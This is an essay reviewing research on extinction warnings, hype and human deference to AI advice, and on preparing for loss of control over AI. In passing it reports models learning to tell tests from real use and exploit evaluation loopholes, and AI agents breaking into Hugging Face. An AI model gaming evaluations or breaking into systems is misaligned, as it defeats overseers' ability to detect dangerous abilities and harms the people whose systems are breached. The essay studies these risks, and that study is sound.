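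*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) traces the same ideas into policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament. A year later Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns about losing control of AI, became chair of one of the groups writing the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm from models "not yet known to exist".

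Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none considered the chips, money or politics that an uncontrollable AI would depend on. They fear that politicians are acting on scenarios whose plausibility nobody has properly checked. They show that the warnings reached lawmakers, but they don't measure what lawmakers dropped as a result. Their example of SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed, also fits their argument poorly. It would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, which is a form of the accountability that critics of extinction talk want.

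Bareis and colleagues argue that resources spent on one future inevitably come from another future or from a present problem. Häggström points out that they need not come from work on present AI harms. A parliamentary committee might hold ten hearings a year on AI, two about extinction and eight about present harms. Suppose an alarming open letter makes it want five on extinction. If it still holds ten hearings on AI, present harms get five instead of eight. If the letter persuades it to hold fifteen, present harms get ten, perhaps at the expense of hearings on farming.

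### What alarming headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on members of the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

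The table gives the main effects of reading the existential headlines. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
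| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Five of the six ratings for immediate harm also rose, though mostly by too little to rule out chance, whereas crowding out would have lowered them. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones after reading about extinction.

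The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for crowding out, though it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category. But that experiment had no British participants, so nobody has repeated the British half of the second experiment.

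Other evidence also suggests that warnings of catastrophe do not crowd out present concerns. Häggström describes a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on present harms. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, found that people who fear uncontrollable AI also tend to worry more about misinformation and weak regulation. That is only a correlation, and general distrust of technology could cause both.

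The experiments can't show how institutions divide their attention, because participants can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas editors have limited space on the front page. Reading five headlines in one sitting also differs from seeing years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

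### Where laws and money went

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for crowding out in policy, funding and public interest during 2023. According to Häggström, Grunewald found that work on present harms had gained attention and resources by the end of the year. For example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, about $114,000 a year in a 2021 grant and about $443,000 a year in an August 2023 grant. That November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms.

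Grunewald's check is now mainly of historical interest, and it has a serious weakness. ChatGPT had made everything about AI more prominent, so the grants might have been even larger without the talk of extinction. The same problem affects the claim that warnings about extinction increased investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the warnings.

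Policy from 2023 also supports both readings. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, privacy and jobs, which is evidence against crowding out. But Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* points out that its most forceful obligations fell on the developers of very large models and future systems, so counting the topics in a policy can overstate how much it does about each. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers, although the organisers said other bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

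Later events are harder to reconcile with the idea that warnings of catastrophe crowd out present concerns. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies in 2025 because it saw them as barriers to innovation. People worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction both lost rules they had wanted.

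The next big summit, held in Paris in February 2025, gave much more room to public-interest AI and the future of work. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Birhane welcomed this but complained that the summit still overlooked corporate power and state surveillance. If talk of extinction had been the main thing keeping surveillance off the agenda, surveillance should have received more attention in Paris.

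Enthusiasm for AI may be a stronger competitor for politicians' attention. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Speeches about AI and work became more common, but in 2026 they were still less than 1% of the total. Chueri and Törnberg classified what speakers wanted to do:

- promote adoption and investment: 55.2%
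- regulate or restrict AI: 21.8%
- train workers: 20.6%
- compensate those who lose out: 2.3%

Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, so they can't test the crowding-out claim directly. But workers' advocates in these parliaments were mostly competing with people who wanted more AI. Migineishvili and colleagues found that reports by 18 American state AI committees similarly stressed benefits more than risks, and often treated the risks superficially.

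American news outlets gave little coverage to the safety and failures of AI systems, and also little to privacy and security, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). The first category is closest to the warnings about losing control and the second is a present concern, so neither seems to have gained coverage at the other's expense.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, used to believe that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. He has since said that he was wrong, and he no longer thinks such talk distracts individuals or has harmed the groups campaigning on present harms. His change of mind is some evidence against the distraction argument, though not proof.

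### Which warnings make people act

Even if warnings of catastrophe don't crowd out other concerns, they can fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that years of warnings about extinction have failed to produce a mass movement. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

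Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then mental health and inequality. Existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but the detailed results show it as worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public about AI, and one of their co-authors works for the campaign agency Blue State. They set out to find a message that would move people, and their result supports the kind of campaign they recommend. But they also believe that AI could cause extinction and say that early warnings of it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail.

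The method also limits the conclusions. Forced choices only rank messages, so a message can come last and still persuade some people. Participants didn't have to sign or send anything, so the test didn't measure whether messages led to action. In separate focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the highest-scoring theme, might therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

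Search data somewhat supports the general point, although Trippenbach and colleagues call the data only illustrative. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly after the May 2023 statement, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Searches for regulation increased in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the difference partly by personal experience. People find it easier to imagine losing a child or a job than losing control of the world to a machine. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample because it influenced opinion and policy. They reply that many of its viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, and that everyone knew about Hiroshima.

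If this is right, warnings about AI escaping control may have become more persuasive since the test, because the Hugging Face break-in gave people a real case to picture. A security breach in which nobody was hurt may still seem remote to most voters, though. Repeating the test would show whether the break-in has made the warnings more persuasive.

### Broad concern, few demands

Most of the opinion figures also come from before the incidents of 2026. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In other polls, around 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet when people ranked society's problems, they put AI below war, climate change and unemployment. So a majority say they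 are worried about AI without expecting their representatives to do much about it.

Some politicians have acted on the more concrete worries. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders warned in a report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Chueri and Törnberg note that a few months later Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres. The bill would slow the development of advanced AI considerably if it passed, so a warning about jobs can lead to the kind of measure that people worried about extinction want. Sanders's warning was also a forecast, which suggests that a warning about the future can still seem concrete.

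Warnings of catastrophe do seem to move specialists, including Trippenbach and colleagues and the many Anthropic employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Specialists can start designing safeguards without mass protests. But they can't make those safeguards binding on their own, and legislators who expect no reward from voters have little reason to do so.

### What this means for support for human control

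Neither main study measured whether people think a person should keep the final say over a decision. Hoes and Gilardi asked about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and none of the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested was about who makes decisions. Support for human control could therefore differ from support for regulation in general.

Some survey evidence hints that public concern about AI's role in decisions is fairly strong. In the five-country survey, Trippenbach and colleagues call one group of affluent, politically active people "World Guardians". In this group, 57% were worried about AI making decisions in warfare and 54% about AI making decisions in politics. They also cite a 2025 European survey in which more than 60% viewed AI and robots at work positively, while 84% wanted careful management to protect privacy and keep workplace decisions transparent.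 Many Europeans apparently welcome the technology but still want limits on how employers use it.

Chueri and Törnberg describe how green and left-wing politicians in Europe have pushed for rights to information, explanation and human oversight when software makes decisions about workers. A campaigner who wants people to control ordinary decisions could start with the story of a driver dismissed by an algorithm. The story would show which decision a person should review, and lawmakers could then require that the reviewer have enough time and authority to reverse it.

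Vague warnings are less useful than specific ones because a reader who knows only that AI is dangerous can't tell whether to ask for a human reviewer, a ban or a better machine. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, journalists referred more often to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without saying what they were.

Control over AI development is harder to connect to everyday experience. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also catch more dangerous models. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits. An age limit on chatbots would not help an officer who has one minute to judge each target. Similarly, a government could respond to fears about jobs with retraining and income support, but workers still couldn't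 overrule the software that decides whom to hire.

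## Do people defer more to an AI they believe is powerful?

Talk of powerful AI weakens people's control over decisions, as the hype argument claims, only if it leads them to accept recommendations they should have rejected. Experiments have tested parts of this claim. What people hear about an AI readily changes what they expect from it, but seems to have less effect on whether they follow its advice. Working conditions probably affect that at least as much.

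### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means trusting a machine too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe its opposite, algorithm aversion, as rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the advice is good. Automation bias can have fatal results. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a combination of machine and human errors, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

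Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer has to approve or reject each one. Assume for now that she never rejects a sound recommendation, and that whenever she rejects a wrong one, she makes the right decision in its place.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors approved | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| Approves nearly everything | 5 | 45 | 4.5% |
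| Checks carefully | 40 | 10 | 1% |

The reviewer who catches 5 errors adds almost no protection. She would have logged 995 approvals and the careful reviewer 960, so an auditor who only counted approvals might think the two reviewers were doing much the same job.

Too much suspicion can also do harm. If the careful reviewer also overrules 90 sound recommendations and gets half of those decisions wrong, the office ends up with 10 + 45 = 55 errors, compared with 50 if it had relied on the machine alone. An experiment therefore has to count responses to good and bad advice separately to show whether people use a machine well.

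### Descriptions change what people expect

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their colleagues asked 310 people to spend about half an hour with a chatbot that offered mental health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

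According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people told that the chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44% of those told that it was malicious did. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) puts the second figure at 24%. By either figure, most people in the "malicious" group did not believe the warning. The "caring" group also rated the chatbot's advice more highly. People who thought well of the chatbot wrote to it more warmly and received warmer answers, which could have confirmed their opinion.

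These descriptions concerned the chatbot's motives, not its power, and people who rate advice highly may not follow it. The researchers suggested that similar statements could make an AI seem more capable than it is and lead people to follow bad advice, but they didn't test this.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues told 64 laboratory participants about an AI that did not exist. Participants saw letters flash on a screen for a twentieth of a second and had to identify each one from a pair. For half of the trials, the researchers said that an AI was adjusting the pace to the participant's stress. They had told some participants that the AI was reliable and improved performance, and others that it was unreliable and made performance worse.

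On average, participants estimated that they would get, or had got, about 142 answers out of 200 right with the AI and 130 without it. The negative description made no clear difference to these estimates. Their actual accuracy was nearly the same with the imaginary AI on (90.1%) and off (89.4%).

The experiment was small, and only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI. The negative description did lower their ratings of overall performance by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but the difference fell short of the researchers' threshold. Kloft and colleagues then gave the negative description to 90 people online and required 46 of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those 46 still expected the AI to help them overall, but they no longer expected it to give them more correct answers. This suggests that a warning has some effect if people have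 to show they understand it.

Other placebo experiments also found that expectations rise easily. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who thought an AI was choosing their word puzzles expected to do better and later rated their performance more highly, but they made no fewer errors. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that an AI label on a computer mouse raised expectations without changing measured or self-rated performance. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) varied the claims about a language model's capability while keeping the model the same, and found that users' evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance.

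The AI offered no advice in the puzzle, letter and mouse experiments, so participants had nothing to defer to. The experiments support the hype argument's claim about expectations, but they didn't test whether people with those expectations would approve a bad recommendation.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn measured something closer to deference. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training"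 or was still in testing.

The better description raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. The effect was larger among people who already trusted AI. Harder rounds, with less time and a more obscured aircraft, raised switching by about 3.5 points.

Deference also varied with people's background in AI. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant switched after receiving advice from the AI.

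| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. They argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little think they understand it, and people who know a lot can see its limits. Familiarity is the measure closest to advanced-AI talk, because it records whether people had heard about AI from friends, family or the news. Moderately familiar people switched ten points more than the least familiar, as critics of hype would expect, but the most familiar switched only three points more.

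This is only a correlation, because the study did not assign people to hear about AI. The figure for the highest knowledge level is especially uncertain, since only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The rates also count good and bad switches together. They include rounds in which the advice matched a participant's first answer, so they understate how often people gave way when the AI disagreed with them.

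Some of the extra knowledge seems to have improved people's judgment. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI corrected a mistake in about half of their relevant switches. Those with the most background did so in nearly 70%.

All the participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly junior personnel would do this job in real life and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the participants. That is a big assumption, because a trained operator may have seen the system fail before and may have to answer for a mistake.

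### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, compared 27 countries and ran six further studies. They found that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. A representative sample of 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test and then said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do tasks such as designing a business plan. Preference for AI was about 0.1 points lower on a seven-point scale for each additional correct answer.

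Belief in AI's power did not explain why people who knew less about it were keener to use it. In another study of 1,000 people, they rated AI as less capable than others did and feared it more, but still wanted to use it more, apparently because it seemed magical and filled them with awe. For tasks that don't seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as a sense of humour, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

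The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) suggests that advertisements stressing AI's "magic" can encourage adoption but may also lead people to overestimate what AI can do.

Tully and colleagues, however, measured willingness to use AI, and someone who is keen to use it may still ignore its answer. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) examined whether people changed a decision after talking to an AI, and found that those with greater AI literacy relied on it more. People who know more about AI may use it less often but rely on it more when they do. The studies also used different tests and tasks, which may explain the disagreement instead. An office can't assume that a general course on AI will make its reviewers more sceptical.

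People who trust a particular AI system more also seem to follow its advice more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much they agreed with the AI's advice. By contrast, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that in earlier studies a person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance. A speech about superintelligence may therefore affect a reviewer's reliance on AI less than a claim about the software she uses.

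### When the advice is usually wrong

Experience can correct a false impression of an AI, but only if people find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant or another adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers controlled how often the adviser argued for the correct answer in the early conversations, then measured whether participants followed its advice in the last one.

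| Did participants learn the correct answers? | Followed an AI that had always been right | Followed an AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

The gap in the second row may be due to chance, because the two kinds of AI did not differ significantly in persuasiveness when participants got no feedback. Even so, people kept following an AI that had been wrong every time.

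Participants relied heavily on the AI from the beginning, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In one experiment they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. This early trust could have come from years of public talk about AI or from good experiences with ChatGPT, and Jones and colleagues didn't separate the two. The questions were also hard enough to make listening to someone else reasonable. In a preliminary test, students choosing between two options got only 47% right.

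*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgment, although its advice was usually wrong. When people weren't paid for accuracy, those with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. Paying them for accuracy partly restored their caution. A reviewer who never admits she doesn't know won't ask for more information that might change her decision.

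### Could a warning make people defer more?

A warning about powerful AI might make people suspicious of AI or convince them that it knows best. A story about a superintelligence that deceives its makers could do both, since it presents the AI as brilliant and hostile.

There is some evidence that people rely more on an AI presented as an expert and less on one presented as having its own values. *Personalized to Persuade* examined several kinds of trust and found that only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which people relied more on an AI when it was presented as an expert, but its own study found that they relied less on a writing assistant when it was presented as having its own values.

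In *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025), calling an AI player in the strategy game StarCraft II "superhuman" led some judges to credit it with advanced planning when a simpler explanation would have done, and others to dismiss its tactics as unfair. The judges seem to have been simulated personas, though, so the result only hints at how people would react.

Belief in AI's abilities can also affect a choice when the AI gives no advice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested 1,305 people on a version of Newcomb's paradox. In the classic puzzle, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone. A second box always holds a small sum. The predictor has already acted when the player chooses, so taking both boxes always adds the small sum. But a player who thinks the predictor can foresee her choice may take only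 the closed box. The experiment used an AI as the predictor and did not tell participants how accurate it was. The results suggest that people who think AI can predict their behaviour may consider fewer possible futures when they decide.

Warnings that AI makes mistakes can make people rely on it less without helping them judge when to rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images with an AI's help. A permanent disclaimer reduced overreliance in at least some versions, and so did highlighting the words the AI was unsure about. But people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad. A reviewer who reacted this way would reject more of the 50 wrong recommendations but also more of the 950 sound ones.

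None of these experiments warned people that AI could escape human control and then measured whether they followed an AI's advice. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction led people to see AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants never had to act on a recommendation. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give one group such a warning, another a promise of superintelligence and a third an article about gardening, and then give everyone the same AI adviser with the same errors.

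A news story about future machines would probably have only a small effect on how much people defer to an AI. Horowitz and Kahn described to people the testing of the system that was advising them, and this changed their behaviour by less than two points. Such a story is less directly connected to the system someone is using. Years of these stories might have a larger effect, which a short experiment would miss.

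### Workload, speed and opacity

A person can have an accurate opinion of AI and still lose control through overwork. Suppose that each of the 1,000 recommendations takes three minutes to check properly. In an eight-hour shift the reviewer can check 160. If she picks them at random, finds every error among them and approves the rest unread, she catches

50 × 160 / 1,000 = 8 errors.

She does barely better than the reviewer who caught 5, even though she doesn't overestimate the machine at all. To catch 40, she would have to check 800 recommendations, which would take 40 hours, unless she could tell which ones were doubtful.

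Talk of powerful AI could still matter through her manager, who might give one person the work of five because he believes the system hardly ever fails. A manager might also do this only to save money. These experiments studied people who receive advice, not managers who decide how many reviewers to hire.

Time pressure adds to the problem. Horowitz and Kahn treat its effect on automation bias as well established, but their own experiment can't isolate it because the harder rounds combined less time with a worse view of the aircraft. When an organisation also makes the machine's answer the default, as in the Patriot accidents, a mistake goes through unless a hurried operator acts to stop it.

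When an AI system is opaque, a reviewer has little to check. Adding explanations doesn't reliably solve this, because they can make wrong answers persuasive too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a study in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while citing sources was associated with less overreliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A reviewer can act on such doubt only if the system lets her see the evidence.

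Many offices also never learn which of their decisions were wrong. Officials who refuse a visa because software rated the applicant as dangerous will rarely find out whether she would have done any harm. They are in a similar position to the participants who got no feedback in the study by Jones and colleagues. A supervisor could provide some feedback by adding cases with known errors to the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The office would then know whether a reviewer catches 5 of 50 errors or 40 of 50.

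## What has to be settled before control is tested, and has settling it early worked?

Reviewers can improve by finding out which errors they missed. Some decisions about machines are too rare for anyone to get that practice, and people who urge preparation are mostly thinking of these decisions. In their view, people at a critical moment have little time and strong reasons to let a machine decide, and they can use only the rules, switches and second opinions that someone set up earlier.

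### Two critical moments

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre of a satellite system built to detect American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether an attack had begun, and he told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew the system was new, and ground radar had picked up nothing. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

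Other people had decided long before that night that an officer would stand between the satellites and the leadership, and that radars would check the satellites independently. Petrov couldn't have arranged either that night. But he later admitted that he hadn't been sure, and a rule that obliged him to report every alarm as an attack could have been disastrous. Preparation helped him because it gave him a second source of evidence and left him free to doubt the first.

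Few people would want to depend on one man's doubts again. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a recorded discussion, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the US National Security Council, says that nuclear states have since built systems that avoid relying on any one person in this way. He also says that armed forces are tempted to use AI to detect incoming attacks because it might be faster than people, and perhaps more accurate, and even a few extra minutes would matter a great deal to a president.

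Planning ahead does not always keep people in charge, either. When Soviet planners prepared for an attack that might kill their leaders, they chose more automation and built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that the country could still retaliate. Chris McGuire, a former White House official in the same discussion, thinks Russia automated because it doesn't trust its own people to use the weapons.

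A company deciding whether to let AI run its AI research would have weeks rather than minutes, but it might be no better able to invent rules. Suppose its model can propose experiments, write the code and interpret the results. Researchers must approve each experiment before it runs, and they get through 40 a day, although the model could run 2,000. The research director hears that a rival dropped such approvals a month ago, and she asks the chief executive to do the same.

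If he agrees, the model could run 60,000 experiments in the first 30 days. Reviewing 40 a day, the researchers would need about four years to check them all, and the later experiments would build on results that nobody had checked. He could still order a halt, but he would not know what the model had changed. The company needs to decide before the request arrives who can refuse it, which test results would justify approving it, what records the model must keep and how to return to human approval. The same people could make those decisions a year earlier, with much less at stake.

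### Why some preparation can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a detailed case for starting early. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does much of the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up enormously. They estimated in March 2025 that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5 times. Together these trends would multiply AI's research effort by 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

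Suppose AI and humans each contribute one unit of research effort at the start of a year. A year later, humans contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total has risen from 2 to about 26. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that a century of technological progress could fit into less than ten years. For that to happen, the trends would have to last until AI matches human researchers, and the extra effort would have to produce results rather than leave researchers waiting for laboratories. They accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics, because experiments in those fields are slow or expensive.

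Human decisions would not speed up at the same rate. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days, and at ten times the speed it would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Some other preparation probably can't wait until superintelligence exists. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country before anyone has a superintelligence to help stop them. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and AI might not shorten that much. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years too, so the people in office when the intelligence explosion starts will probably make the decisions. A sceptic might still argue for waiting, because preparation won't matter if the superintelligence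 turns out hostile, and if it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some work, and see little point in searching by hand for new drugs just before AI transforms the search.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a government thinks it has a 20% chance of controlling everything after superintelligence arrives and an 80% chance of controlling nothing. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20%, so it has a reason to sign an agreement to share. Once a country has won, it would have to give most of what it controls away to keep that agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will make promises easier to enforce, but governments would have to sign before they had that technology.

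Their argument also applies to the company in the example. Machine-learning researchers can refuse to work for an employer that crosses an agreed line, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to lose most of this influence once AI automates their research. If the company's researchers wait until the approvals end, they may have little bargaining power left.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to agree in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of the explosion. Otherwise each advance may look modest, and nobody will feel that the moment has come. They suggest the point at which AI has automated 50% of machine-learning researchers' labour. This would be hard to measure fairly. A laboratory where AI writes 80% of the code but chooses only 10% of the experiments could report a figure above or below 50%, depending on what it counts.

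Early planners will also miss things. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that nobody in 1925 could have foreseen many of the next century's major challenges. They therefore see particular promise in measures that would help in many situations, such as ensuring that civil servants can use advanced AI securely. Detailed rules for a technology that nobody has seen are less likely to help.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

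Governments face a similar difficulty with much nearer-term risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend a policy, so they support neither acting early nor waiting.

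One partial solution is an if-then commitment, in which a company or government decides now what it will do if a test shows that AI has acquired a particular ability. It takes on most of the burden only if the test shows this. Many AI companies have adopted some version of this approach. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, though most such measures remain voluntary.

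An if-then commitment works only if the test that triggers it is reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. The promised safeguard also has to be ready in time. If it is still eight months from ready when a test finds the ability, the company has in effect promised to stop for eight months, and its rivals may not stop.

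The evidence can also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident doesn't contradict that conclusion, because OpenAI later shut down and quarantined the main model involved, but a policymaker who read the report in February might not have expected such an incident so soon.

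### How long early rules have taken

The Pentagon published its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023, as War on the Rocks recounts. The first version came two years before states began talks on such weapons in Geneva. The department could write a directive for its own staff without the agreement of Russia or any other country. The directive has also lasted, though partly because its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" left commanders a good deal of freedom.

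The American rule on nuclear weapons began as an idea that few nuclear specialists cared about. Think tanks and academics had discussed AI and nuclear weapons for some years before a US commission on AI recommended, in January 2021, that nuclear states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of these weapons. McGuire proposed a similar statement at the White House that summer. He remembers defence officials reacting with "Okay, that's weird" and wondering why anyone would let AI decide.

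The sentence appeared in the October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's statement of nuclear policy. In it, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. McGuire says the sentence was included almost "because they had bigger fish to fry". Vaddi calls it the first official policy of its kind among the five recognised nuclear powers. However, the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* dates a British pledge to June 2022 and a joint American, British and French pledge to that August.

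This is fairly good evidence that reasoning ahead can work. Specialists had the idea ready before any American president wanted to automate the decision, and officials had no reason to fight it. It is weaker evidence for the value of talking about superintelligence, because neither Vaddi nor McGuire says the sentence depended on forecasts of it. The sentence also required the military to give up little. McGuire argues that removing the president from the first decision would add great risk for little benefit, since the American chain of command is reliable. Military planners would have had more reason to object if they had been giving up something they wanted.

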